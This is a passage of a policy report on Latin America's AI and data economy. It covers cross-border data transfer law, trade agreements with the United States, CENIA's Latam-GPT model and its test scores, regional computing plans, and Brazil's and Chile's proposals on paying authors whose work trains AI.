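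Low investment and a shortage of skills and research therefore probably explain most of the region's gap in AI, and data leaving the region explains a small part. But the outflow of data may also reduce investment. Investors prefer companies with data that rivals cannot get, so a start-up in Bogotá with no access to Colombians' searches or chats may struggle to raise money. If it fails, the cause looks like a shortage of investment. This effect is likely to be strongest in advertising, online search and consumer chatbots, where foreign companies hold nearly all the useful records, and much weaker in farming, mining or banking, where local companies hold their own data.

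## Data protection law and trade agreements

Chile's data protection law determines whether the hospital in Santiago may send its patients' scans to a foreign firm. How far Chile can tighten that law depends partly on the trade agreements it has signed, and many of its neighbours are in the same position.

### How personal data may legally leave a country

Most data protection laws in the region borrow from European law, which allows personal data to be sent abroad mainly through adequacy decisions, standard contracts or consent.

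An adequacy decision is an official finding that another country protects personal data well enough. Colombia's data protection authority put the United States on its list of adequate countries in 2017, so a Colombian bank that copies customer records to a server in Virginia needs no extra safeguard for sending them there. One decision covers every company, which keeps compliance costs low, but it can become outdated if the other country changes its laws.

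Companies can use standard contracts to send data to countries without such a decision. A regulator writes clauses in which the foreign recipient promises to keep the data secure, use it only for the agreed purpose and answer requests from the people it describes. The sender and recipient copy these clauses into their contract. In October 2023 Argentina approved a set of clauses from a network of Latin American, Spanish and Portuguese regulators, according to Baker McKenzie's *AAIP approves use of IADPN model contractual clauses*. A company could in principle use much the same text in several countries. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so a US cloud provider that accepts the clauses must still obey a warrant under the CLOUD Act.

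Consent is the weakest of the legal routes for transferring personal data abroad, since few people can judge a foreign country's privacy law. Argentine law bans transfers to countries without adequate protection unless the person expressly agrees or a narrow exception applies, such as public health, according to ITIF (2025), a US technology policy think tank.

### Brazil's rules and the data they miss

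Brazil's data protection law, in force since 2020, offers all these routes. According to *Navigating the Digital Divide* (Morosini, Tasquetto and Maciel, 2024), Argentina and Uruguay were the only Latin American countries that the European Union considered adequate in 2024. Brazil joined them in January 2026, when it and the EU recognised each other's data protection as adequate. That decision did not cover the United States, so the shop chain in Recife would normally rely on standard clauses to send data to its rented US servers. The ANPD published Brazil's clauses in August 2024 and gave companies a year to adopt them. A company that uses consent instead must ask for it separately from its other terms and tell people that their data will go abroad.

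Brazil's rules on international data transfers don't cover data that a foreign company collects directly from users. The 2024 regulation from the ANPD, the country's data protection authority, defines a transfer as one organisation sending data to another abroad. If a teacher in Recife types a question into a chatbot run directly from California, no Brazilian organisation sends anything, so the regulation classes this as international collection. The company must still follow the rest of Brazilian law, but it needs neither an adequacy decision nor standard clauses. The transfer rules therefore affect hospitals, banks and shops much more than the chatbots that worry critics most.

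### Chile's postponed law

Chile's current data protection law dates from 1999 and created no regulator. A patient who objects to what a hospital did with their scan has to go to court, where the usual maximum fine is about US$750. The law also sets almost no conditions for sending data abroad.

The new law, No. 21.719, has transfer rules much like Brazil's and creates a Personal Data Protection Agency. It raises the maximum fine to about US$1.5 million, or up to 4% of annual revenue for large companies that repeat the most serious violations. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but in November Congress approved postponing it to 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026).

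The agency should have been working by 1 June 2026. Because it was not, associations of large companies asked for a delay, citing legal uncertainty, according to *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (Marusic, 2026). Their concern was reasonable, because the agency has to list the adequate countries and publish the model contracts, and the hospital cannot use either until it does. But the government caused the uncertainty by missing its own deadline, and patients are bearing the consequences.

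The postponement of Chile's data protection law does not change companies' obligations, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reports that the postponement also brings forward the appointment of the data protection agency's board, and that the government expects the agency to decide before October 2027 how it will apply the law.

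### How much the authorities can enforce

According to ECLAC, 11 of 19 countries have updated laws and a dedicated authority, but Chile shows why this count is only a starting point. A country can pass a modern law years before anyone enforces it, and an authority may lack the money or powers to influence a large company.

The ANPD's first fine, in July 2023, was R$14,400 (about US$3,000) for a small telemarketing firm. Brazilian law allows fines of up to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million (about US$9 million) per violation. The cap starts to apply at R$2.5 billion in revenue, so a company that earns R$25 billion in Brazil risks at most 0.2% of that revenue per violation. The ANPD has had more effect by ordering companies to stop specific practices, as it did with Meta and World. In September 2025 the government turned it into a full regulatory agency and created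 200 specialist posts.

Argentina's privacy law, one of the most respected in the region, still sets a maximum fine of 100,000 pesos for a violation. That was $100,000 when Congress passed the law in 2000 and a peso was worth a dollar. After two decades of inflation, it is less than $100.

Mexico weakened its data protection institutions in March 2025, when the government abolished the independent authority, INAI, and gave its privacy work to a ministry that reports to the president. INAI had an annual budget of about 1 billion pesos (roughly US$50 million), which also paid for its work on freedom of information. A ministry can investigate foreign companies just as well, but it is less likely to rule against the government that runs it.

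### What privacy laws leave out

Suppose the hospital in Santiago removes everything that could identify a patient from 50,000 scans and sends them to a foreign firm. Even Chile's new law would not apply, because the scans are no longer personal data. The firm could train a model on them and sell it to Chilean hospitals. Chile may earn nothing from the scans, even though the patients' privacy is protected.

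Data protection law is meant to protect people, so this is not a defect. Standard clauses cover security, purpose and individual rights, and leave the parties to set the price. Data protection laws do not cover records of crops, mines or weather, which foreign firms may also value. Better enforcement would reduce unwanted tracking and give Lucía more say over her chats, but it would not by itself raise any Latin American country's income from data.

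### How trade agreements limit governments

A trade agreement may forbid data rules that go beyond privacy, such as a requirement to keep certain data in the country. Three agreements in force have detailed articles on data: the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), and the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile wrote with Singapore and New Zealand.

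| Agreement | Main rule on data | Room for exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA | No party "shall prohibit or restrict" transfers for business, or make companies keep computing facilities in its territory | Transfers: limits "necessary to achieve a legitimate public policy objective". Local computing: only the treaty's general exceptions | In force since 2020 |
| CPTPP | Each party "shall allow" transfers for business, and may not demand local computing facilities | Both rules: limits that serve a "legitimate public policy objective" and go no further than it requires | In force for Mexico (2018), Peru (2021) and Chile (2023) |
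| DEPA | The parties "affirm their level of commitments" on transfers and local computing | As in the CPTPP; the treaty's dispute procedure does not cover these articles | In force for Chile since 2021 |

Suppose Mexico required all private hospitals to store scans on Mexican servers, and a US company that runs clinics there objected. The US government could ask for a panel of trade experts. Mexico could invoke the general exception for protecting privacy, but it would have to show that this protection required local storage. If Mexico lost and kept the rule, the United States could withdraw trade benefits of similar value, for example on car parts. Governments often drop such ideas before anyone brings a case because an unrelated industry, in this example carmakers, could end up paying for the rule.

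Mexico could impose the same rule on public hospitals. The data chapters of both the USMCA and the CPTPP exclude government purchasing and information held by or for a government. The agreements therefore let a government keep its own records in the country, for example on a state-run cloud.

Trade agreements leave much less room for industrial policy than for data protection. If Peru wanted foreign chatbot companies to store Peruvians' chats in Lima so that local start-ups could use them, it would have to persuade a panel that this was a legitimate public policy objective and not a disguised restriction on trade. The CPTPP requires its members to have some legal protection for personal data, but under a footnote, laws that only enforce companies' voluntary promises are enough.

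Morosini and colleagues describe Latin American countries as mostly "rule-takers" that copy the approach of larger partners and then repeat it in agreements with one another. By a count they cite, countries in the region had signed 53% of all trade agreements with provisions on electronic commerce and data flows. More than half of those agreements were with other developing countries, most of them Latin American. Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Panama did the most to spread the CPTPP's rules, while the Mercosur countries were slower to negotiate on the subject. Chinese agreements with Chile, Ecuador and Nicaragua contain no binding rule on free data flows.

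In October 2023 the Biden administration departed from the US model by withdrawing support at the World Trade Organization for proposals on data flows, local storage and source code. It did so to keep "enough policy space" for debate at home. Latin American countries that had accepted these rules in earlier treaties remained bound by them.

### The new agreements with Washington

In 2025 the Trump administration imposed extra tariffs on most countries and offered reductions to those that signed "reciprocal" agreements. In November it announced frameworks for such agreements with Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala. Guatemala's commitments included "ensuring the free transfer of data across trusted borders", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

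| Country | Commitment on data | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | Ensure free transfers for business and recognise the United States as adequate | 29 January 2026 |
| Argentina | Recognise the United States as adequate | 5 February 2026 |
| Ecuador | Try to recognise the United States as adequate by 31 December 2026 | 13 March 2026 |

These summaries follow Digital Policy Alert's *El Salvador and United States adopted Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* and its entries on Argentina and Ecuador. El Salvador and Ecuador also agreed to accept certificates from the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules system, in which approved bodies check that companies follow a shared set of privacy principles. The agreements with Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala take effect five to 30 days after the governments complete their notifications, according to *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), a comparison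 by the technology industry association CCIA. Argentina's takes effect after 60 days.

Argentina's agreement is not yet in force. The government had sent it to the Senate by 2 December 2026 and wants Congress to approve it by 31 December, according to El Litoral's *El Gobierno giró al Senado el pacto de comercio e inversión recíprocos* (2026). Congress can accept or reject the text but not amend it.

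The obligations fall mostly on Argentina. The agreement's digital chapter bars Argentina, but not the United States, from imposing digital services taxes that discriminate "in law or in fact" against US companies. The words "in fact" matter because a tax on platforms with more than $1 billion in revenue could fall almost entirely on American firms without mentioning nationality. Of all the digital clauses, this one most directly affects a country's share of the income. Both countries promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Argentina also may not demand a US company's source code as a condition of doing business, but a regulator can still require it for a specific investigation.

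The agreement has no panel to settle disputes. If one country thinks the other has broken the terms, it can act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". Either country may also impose new tariffs for reasons such as economic security, so Argentina has no guarantee that the lower tariffs will last. Either side can leave with six months' notice.

### Argentina's room to regulate

González Kelly argues in *Geoeconomics and Digital Autonomy* that financial need made the concession on data the least damaging choice for Argentina. In early November 2025, Argentina's Treasury reportedly held about $148 million at the central bank and owed the International Monetary Fund an interest payment of about $796 million. Argentina paid on 7 November, apparently with help from a currency swap with the US Treasury. Six days later, Argentina and the United States announced the framework. González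 Kelly accepts that President Milei and President Trump share a political outlook, but argues that ideology alone would have led to general deregulation, whereas Milei's government kept or expanded the state's role in cybersecurity and intelligence.

Debt may well have made it harder for Argentina to refuse, but the timing is not enough to distinguish its effect from that of the tariffs or Milei's own preferences. Washington announced the four frameworks together, and all four countries were under pressure from the tariffs. Guatemala accepted a similar commitment despite having one of the region's lowest public debts. Colombia had also recognised the United States as adequate eight years earlier, without a comparable emergency.

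The terms are better evidence of lost autonomy. Argentina's data protection authority normally assesses a country's laws before deciding whether they are adequate, but here the government promised the United States a finding of adequacy first. González Kelly notes that no technical assessment is publicly known and that the United States has no general federal privacy law. *What Does the Argentina–US Agreement Entail for IT Matters?*, a commentary by the law firm Marval, points out that the commitment refers to the criteria the authority already applies, so the authority would have to fit those criteria to a conclusion it did not reach.

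Public Citizen, a US consumer group, argues that the digital concessions follow what large technology companies demanded from US trade officials. It says Argentina and Guatemala agreed to "unregulated" data flows, but that description is too strong. Recognition of the United States would remove the extra safeguards for sending data there, but companies in Argentina would still need a legal basis to use the data and would have to let people see, correct and delete it.

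Supporters of open flows say the old rules did harm too. ITIF argues that Argentina's conditions make it harder for foreign companies to move data and push them to isolate some of it locally. *The Latin American regulatory environment for digital trade* (Loria Obando, Mulder and Ferencz, 2022) argues that more uniform rules would increase confidence and therefore trade. It cites a survey of 1,430 firms in the region, in which nine of the 20 main concerns related to cross-border electronic commerce.

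Their argument is strongest for small exporters. Suppose a software firm in Medellín sells $200,000 a year to customers in eight countries, and checking each country's privacy rules costs $4,000. The firm would spend $32,000, or 16% of its sales. If all eight countries accepted the same standard contract, it would spend $4,000, or 2%. Either sum would be negligible for a large American platform. But this argument supports common rules, which can be strict, as the shared Ibero-American contract clauses are.

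There is little evidence that lighter rules bring more trade. Loria Obando and colleagues scored countries' restrictions on digital services from 0 (none) to 1. In 2019 the 13 Latin American countries averaged 0.190, barely above the 0.179 average for all 54 countries in the index. Uruguay, a successful software exporter, had more restrictions than the average rich country, while Guatemala and Paraguay had fewer. The index covers much besides privacy, including payment systems and telecommunications, and leaves out the preferences that countries grant in trade agreements.

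Argentina's expected gains from its deal lie mostly outside the data economy. The agreement raises its US beef quota by about 80,000 tonnes, to 100,000, which the government thinks could increase exports by up to $800 million, El Litoral reports. If that estimate is right, the country may well gain overall, but the money would go to ranchers, and the people whose data moves more freely would have no claim to it.

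The agreement could also make it harder for Argentina to receive personal data from Europe. In January 2024 the European Commission confirmed that Argentina protects personal data adequately, according to Baker McKenzie's *New adequacy decision obtained from the European Union*, so a Spanish company can send customer records to a call centre in Córdoba without special contracts. The EU recognises the United States only for companies that join a certification scheme. If Argentina recognised the whole country, Europeans' records could pass through Argentina to American firms outside that scheme, and the Commission might reconsider Argentina's status. Argentina could reduce the risk by limiting its recognition to certified companies too, if the United States accepted that as fulfilling the agreement.

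## Building shared data, models and computing in the region

Trade agreements restrict what governments can demand of foreign companies, but they leave governments largely free to process more data at home. A government can open its own records, buy computers for its researchers or pay for an AI model. The region's best-known attempt is Latam-GPT, a language model that Chile's CENIA presented in February 2026.

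### How CENIA built Latam-GPT

CENIA began in October 2023 by asking universities, libraries, ministries and foundations for text. More than 40 institutions in 12 countries supplied over 900 gigabytes, nine times the original target, according to the Spanish edition of ECLAC's index, *ILIA 2025* (CEPAL, 2025). That is about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the time CENIA published the model, more than 75 institutions had joined and the training text had grown to 297 billion tokens, according to the model's description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

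CENIA did not have enough regional text to train a strong model from scratch, so it built Latam-GPT from Llama 3.1, which Meta had released in July 2024. It chose the version with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which Meta had already trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. CENIA continued that training with the regional text, then used example conversations to teach the model to follow instructions. Meta's licence requires the names of models built on Llama to begin with "Llama" (Câmara, 2026, *Inherited Weights*), so Latam-GPT's official name is Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0.

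In *Latam GPT*, Florez (2026) estimated that the computing for the continued training, which he led, cost about $360,000. He estimated that training a model of the same size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would cost $1.2 million. The second figure looks low, because that run would need 6.7 times as much computing as the continued training but cost only 3.3 times as much. Two trillion tokens is also about an eighth of what Meta used to train Llama. At the prices his two estimates imply, a run as long as Llama's would cost between $9 million and $19 million, before salaries and failed attempts.

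Euronews (2026) put Latam-GPT's funding at $550,000, mainly from the development bank CAF, while CEPAL put the total investment at nearly $3 million. The larger figure probably includes CENIA's own staff and other resources.

CENIA trained the first version mainly on rented Amazon servers, some of them in the United States. Text that institutions had shared in the name of digital sovereignty therefore went to the United States, as Lucía's chats did, but CENIA decided what the text would be used for, kept it and got the resulting model.

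### Consent limits how much text CENIA can collect

By 2025 CENIA had gathered 4.5 trillion tokens, only about 4% of them by agreement with institutions. The rest came from web pages and other contributions. The first 40 institutions supplied an average of about 5 billion tokens each. At that rate, matching Llama's 15.6 trillion through agreements alone would take about 3,100 institutions. TeleSemana (2026) reports that the 2026 index describes the agreements as a limit on scale and calls for rules that suit research, such as a text and data mining exception.

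The consent also covers little of the finished model's training data. Even if willing institutions supplied every token that CENIA added, those tokens would be about 2% of the total. Meta assembled the rest, largely from public web pages, without asking each author. CENIA also created synthetic text to fill gaps, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. An institution can also consent without its authors' agreement, as when a university library shares theses whose authors expected only other researchers to read them. CENIA removes personal details from the text, and Datysoc, a Uruguayan research group, advises it on copyright.

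Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* cites Switzerland's in-house model, Apertus, as proof that sovereign AI is possible. Swiss universities trained it from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens of public text. They left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling and treated silence as consent. This weaker form of consent gave them about 50 times as much text as CENIA used. The Swiss also had a national supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced chips, which no Latin American country has.

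The amount of text matters less when developers adapt an existing model than when they train one from scratch. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) adapted a small Llama model to Portuguese with 100 billion tokens, then repeated the work with text chosen for its educational and scientific content. The second version used a tenth of the data and a fifth of the computing, and did better on Portuguese tests, according to *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026). Both versions had 7 billion parameters, a tenth of Latam-GPT's size, so the result may not hold for larger models. But it suggests that CENIA could gain more from choosing its text well than from signing hundreds more agreements.

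### What the adaptation gained and lost

CENIA published Latam-GPT on 1 June 2026 without any test scores. Vladimir Araujo, a language-model researcher who has written papers with members of the CENIA team, tested it himself for *Local Knowledge at a Price*, comparing it with the model it was built on and with two newer open models from Google and Alibaba.

| Test, in Spanish | Latam-GPT (70 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1, its base (70 billion) | Google's Gemma 4 (31 billion) | Alibaba's Qwen3.6 (27 billion) |
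|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic reasoning (MMLU-ProX) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| Latin American culture (CHOCLO) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |

Latam-GPT scored slightly higher than Llama on questions about the region's food, places, traditions and public figures, and much lower on almost everything else. Engineers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. Training on new text changes the same parameters that hold the old abilities, so text about Peruvian festivals can make a model worse at mathematics. Florez, a member of the project, reports the same problem, with accuracy on one general test falling from 73% to 63%. To limit the loss, his team tried smaller adjustments to the model and mixed science and mathematics text back into the training data.

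Most of Latam-GPT's lead over Gemma on the culture test came from Llama, the model it was built on, although Araujo credits the regional text. Latam-GPT beat Gemma by 8.2 points, but Llama had already beaten Gemma by 6.3. The most likely reason is that Llama has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma, so it can store more facts. CENIA's text can account for only the remaining 1.9 points. CENIA also wrote the test, which may favour the kind of material it collected.

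Other results confirm that models know less about Latin America than about Spain, though the gap can be small. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered 81.5% of questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America and 88.0% of those about Spain. Mistral-large, a French model, scored 85.4% and 87.6%. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, did no better than medium-sized general models.

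### Few users so far

Latam-GPT has attracted little use. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page showed 891 downloads, though this count misses anyone who uses the model through another organisation's server. Running the model is expensive for most of the organisations it is meant to help. It needs about 140 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips just to load, so a town hall would need several of the most expensive chips.

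In 2025 CEPAL counted 15 Chilean public-sector projects that used Latam-GPT directly or indirectly, for tasks such as municipal paperwork and public purchasing. In October 2026 there was still no finished application for companies or the public, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). Microsoft had just promised $250,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud service, where Latam-GPT already ran, and planned case studies with CENIA in education, health and public services. CENIA's move from Amazon to Microsoft shows that it isn't locked in to one provider, though it still depends on American clouds.

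Bove (2026) reports in *Inteligencia artificial* that CENIA's chief executive, Rodrigo Durán, does not aim to compete with other initiatives. The project has been better at producing things others can reuse, including its culture test and its engineers' experience of running the training.

### Brazil's plan and the region's missing budgets

Brazil's government promised R$23 billion (roughly US$4.4 billion) for 2024–2028 in the AI plan it announced in 2024, according to *Infraestrutura ainda é desafio para soberania digital* (Strickland and Borges, 2026). The plan covers computing, Portuguese-language models, training for specialists and a "Brazilian cloud" that the state and companies would develop together.

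The government has given much more detail about its planned spending than about what it has spent. On 12 August 2026, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) reported that the government had changed its plan and now intended to have two supercomputers, one American and one Chinese. Eight days later the government announced a R$2.5 billion package. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA* (2026) reports that it includes R$1 billion for a supercomputer in Rio Grande do Norte and more than R$1.3 billion for advanced computing and chip development. Inversor Latam's *Brasil anunció una inversión de 2.300 millones de reales en IA* (2026) describes the second project, in Rio de Janeiro, as a partnership with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. The package is about a ninth of the plan's total and came in its third year.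 In September the government still planned to buy the supercomputer by tender.

Brazil's government expects its planned supercomputer to rank among the world's ten largest, according to InfoMoney's *Brasil terá supercomputador entre os 10 maiores do mundo* (2026). It could do so only on a list that excludes companies' machines. If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of servers and cables, R$1 billion would buy about 3,800 chips, while xAI's cluster had 100,000 in 2024. Still, the purchase would more than double the capacity that the 2025 index lists for Brazil, most of which belongs to Petrobras.

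The plan will not end Brazil's dependence on imported chips. Romes Heriberto de Araújo, a software engineering professor in Brasília, told Strickland and Borges that total self-sufficiency "is an illusion". He thinks Brazil has the best chance in fields where it is already strong, above all farming, because foreign products don't solve problems with tropical weather and local pests.

Most of Brazil's neighbours have AI strategies without budgets. Colombia is the exception. Its 2025 plan provides about 479 billion pesos (roughly US$115 million) up to 2030, or about $2 per person, compared with about $20 in Brazil. ECLAC warns that strategies without budgets, timetables or measurable targets may remain "largely aspirational".

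### Sharing a supercomputer

Engineers estimate the calculations needed to train a model by multiplying its parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. For Latam-GPT that is 6 × 70 billion × 300 billion, or about 1.3 × 10²³ calculations. Florez calculated that 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips could do this in six days, but each chip would have to run at about twice its peak speed for the number format most training uses. The table is based on chips running at a more realistic 40% of that peak and costing $50,000 each.

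| Machine | Chips | Time to adapt a model as CENIA did | Time to train Llama 3.1 70B from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented servers, as in Florez's estimate | 128 | 4 weeks | 4 years |
| A $4.5 million machine | About 90 | 6 weeks | Nearly 6 years |
| Brazil's planned R$1 billion machine | About 3,800 | 1 day | 7 weeks |

The middle row matches the budget of a supercomputer that the University of Tarapacá, in northern Chile, has been installing for later versions of Latam-GPT. The machine could adapt several models a year but is too small to train one from scratch.

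The best argument for sharing is that a country training one large model a year would leave a machine like Brazil's free for the other 45 weeks, and the machine would be out of date within about five years. The ILIA suggests regional consortia for this reason. Europe already does this with LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that the European Union and about ten countries paid for together. Each country receives computing time in proportion to its contribution.

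A similar scheme in Latin America would have to settle who pays and whose researchers get computing time first. If Brazil paid for nearly everything, researchers in Asunción would depend on the Brazilian government's priorities instead of Amazon's prices. The scheme would also need engineers who can run jobs on thousands of chips at once, and few countries in the region have many of them.

### Opening public records

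Publishing data that the state already holds costs much less than a supercomputer. ECLAC's paper for the United Nations puts the region's average for open data availability at 37.3 out of 100, but this looks like a mistake. In the 2025 index, the average for data is 47.73, and 37.32 is the average for human talent. The highest score ECLAC gives, 66 for Chile, does match the index's data score of 65.77. Only Chile, Brazil, Mexico and Uruguay score above 60 for data.

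Governments need to standardise data as well as publish it. Brazil has large public collections of health, census, farm and climate data, but de Araújo calls them scattered, poorly standardised and held in systems that cannot exchange information. If a start-up in Recife wanted to predict dengue outbreaks from hospital admissions and rainfall, and one agency reported by week and municipality while the other reported by month and river basin, the start-up would spend much of its budget making the two match. A government can standardise the data once so that each user does not have to repeat this work.

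A company in California can download the same open data as a local start-up. Vladimir Araujo considers this an advantage because every model would then learn about Latin America, and the data would remain useful long after today's models are obsolete. Critics of data extraction may see it as another free export. Open data improves the services that people in the region can use, but it doesn't guarantee local firms a share of the income.

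### Better models that anyone can download

The main objection to regional models is that far better ones are available free or for a small fee. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can run them. In Vladimir Araujo's tests, two such models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, beat Latam-GPT by more than 30 points on academic reasoning, despite having less than half as many parameters. He also cites a count of five leading open-weight models released in a single month. When CENIA published Latam-GPT, its base model was already almost two years old.

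Florez answers that whoever owns the models captures the gains in productivity, while everyone else pays rent. He is right about closed models, whose owners can raise prices or withdraw the models. The argument is much weaker for open models, because a university that has downloaded one can keep using that version whatever its maker does later. But the maker could keep the next version closed, and the university would then fall steadily further behind.

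Users of a downloaded model also remain dependent on its developer. Câmara argues that adapting the model leaves most of what matters unchanged, including the licence, much of the model's knowledge and the way it divides text into tokens. Companies usually charge by the token. He found that even with the best global system he tested, the same legal text took 23% more tokens in Spanish than in English, 15% more in Portuguese and more than twice as many in Guaraní.

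Câmara, who founded a company that develops its own models, also reports that a vocabulary built from Portuguese is about 24% cheaper for Quechua and Guaraní, but his measure doesn't show this. He divides the tokens needed for each language by the tokens the same system needs for English. If one system needs 1,000 tokens for an English text and 1,590 for the Quechua version, its ratio is 1.59. If another needs 1,500 and 1,815, its ratio is only 1.21, even though it uses more tokens for the Quechua. A Portuguese vocabulary probably needs more tokens for English, which would lower every ratio.

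### Training, adapting or renting

| | Train from scratch | Adapt an open model | Rent a foreign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing before anyone uses it | $9–19 million for a model like Llama 3.1 70B | About $360,000 | None |
| Cost of use | Chips, whether busy or idle | The same | A fee per token |
| Control | Developer chooses the data, vocabulary and licence | Developer keeps its copy, but inherits the base's licence and vocabulary | Supplier sets the terms and can withdraw the model |
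| Quality | At this price, about that of a good model from 2024 | Close to the base at best, with some added local knowledge | The best available |

For small users, paying by the token for a hosted model is usually cheapest. Suppose a ministry gives teachers like Lucía an assistant, and each asks ten questions on 200 school days, at 1,000 tokens a question. Each teacher then uses 2 million tokens a year, which cost $2 at an invented price of $1 per million. Running a model of Latam-GPT's size on four rented chips at $3 an hour each costs about $105,000 a year, however few people use it. With 10,000 teachers, paying by the token costs $20,000. Running its own model becomes cheaper for the ministry only above about 52,000 teachers, if the four chips can handle that many.

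A ministry that wants more control can run a good open model without paying for any training. It can then add local knowledge by retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant page along with the question. If Lucía asks what the Colombian curriculum requires for fractions, the software finds the page and the model answers from it. Araujo suggests that this often costs less than further training and stays more up to date. The ministry can correct a page the same day and use the same collection with a better model next year. If it rents the model, though, every page the software retrieves goes to the supplier.

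Adaptation therefore has a narrow but real use. CENIA can repeat the process on a newer base model for a few hundred thousand dollars, reusing the regional text, and its engineers learn skills the region lacks. Training in the region makes most sense for languages that foreign companies have little commercial reason to serve well, such as Quechua and Guaraní. These languages have the least text, and their speakers have the strongest claim to decide how others use it. CENIA hoped to include Indigenous languages, but it has optimised the first version of Latam-GPT only for Spanish, Portuguese and English.

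## Charging for data or setting conditions on its use

Latam-GPT and Brazil's planned supercomputer cost public money long before they bring any in. Governments can instead leave the processing to foreign companies and have them pay for the data, share it or accept conditions on its use. Few such policies are in force in Latin America, and some could lead to US tariffs that might cost more than the policies raise.

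### Paying authors whose work trains AI

Brazil's AI bill, No. 2338/2023, contains the region's most detailed plan for paying authors. A Senate committee considered 197 amendments before the full Senate passed the bill in December 2024, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026). *Indicação 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026), a note for the Brazilian Institute of Lawyers, reproduces the copyright chapter.

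Suppose a US company has trained a chatbot on the novels of a writer in Porto Alegre. Under the Senate's text, the company would have to publish a summary of the protected works it used, within the limits of trade secrecy. The writer could forbid the use of her books. If she allowed it, the company would owe her money unless she waived payment. She could negotiate the amount herself or through a collective society. It would depend partly on the company's size and on how far the chatbot competes with her novels. If she refused only after the training, she could still claim damages.

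The bill's text and data mining exception would let universities, museums, archives and libraries copy works without permission or payment to research and develop AI, provided they had lawful access, copied no more than they needed and had no commercial purpose. Institutions linked to companies that sell AI could not use it. A start-up in Recife would therefore have to pay authors, as Google would, though it would probably pay less.

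Chile's government took the opposite approach in the AI bill it sent to Congress in 2024. It proposed to let anyone, including companies, copy lawfully published works for statistical analysis without permission or payment, as long as the copying was not a disguised way of exploiting the works themselves. That would help foreign developers as much as CENIA and Chilean start-ups.

Brazil's bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies since 2025. A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until deputies and senators could agree on a text (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Gandelman wrote in July that deputies were discussing whether to delete all or part of the copyright chapter. In August the committee had still not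 presented its report (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026).

Opponents mainly fear that payment will discourage AI development in Brazil. At the August debate, Sérgio Branco, who directs a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, supported disclosure of training data but warned against rules that make the country less competitive. Supporters can answer that the bill scales payments to the size of the company. That would lower a start-up's payments, but the start-up would still have to find and negotiate with thousands of rights holders, which is easier for a company with Google's resources.

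The bill could also miss the companies it is mainly aimed at, because its five copyright articles don't address training done abroad. A US judge ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was legal under US law. An American company could therefore train a chatbot in the United States on Brazilian novels, argue that Brazilian copyright law did not apply there, and sell the chatbot in Brazil, while a Brazilian competitor had to pay copyright holders. Brazil could close this gap by applying the copyright duties to any company that sells a model in Brazil, wherever the model was trained. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to companies that sell models in Europe.

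Only authors who live in Brazil, or in countries that pay Brazilian authors on equivalent terms, could collect payment. A Brazilian developer would owe American novelists nothing as long as the United States had no equivalent payment for Brazilian authors. This would keep money in the country, but the US government could argue that it breaks the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which generally requires countries to treat foreign authors like their own. Gandelman cites the same treaty to defend the chapter, arguing that deleting it would endanger rights the treaty protects.

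There is little evidence of what authors would receive. In 2025 the US company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, which probably excluded most Latin American ones. In Brazil, the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI and reached a settlement, and O Estado de S. Paulo has licensed its content. Without a general rule, only large publishers like these are likely to be paid.

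At the Chamber's hearings, people worried that money paid under the bill would not reach individual writers. Bloggers would get very little. In a hypothetical case where developers paid $50 million a year into a fund for 10 million people who had published something online, each person would receive $5 a year, before subtracting the cost of finding them.

### Taxing foreign platforms' sales

A digital services tax is a percentage of what a company earns from customers or users in a country. Governments tax sales because large platforms can report much of their profit elsewhere. *The era of platforms and the development of data marketplaces* (Da Silva and Núñez, 2022), an ECLAC paper, calls the tax gap between platforms and traditional companies a major challenge that countries need to tackle together. Governments negotiated for years at the OECD over a shared rule on taxing the largest multinationals,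 but have not brought it into force.

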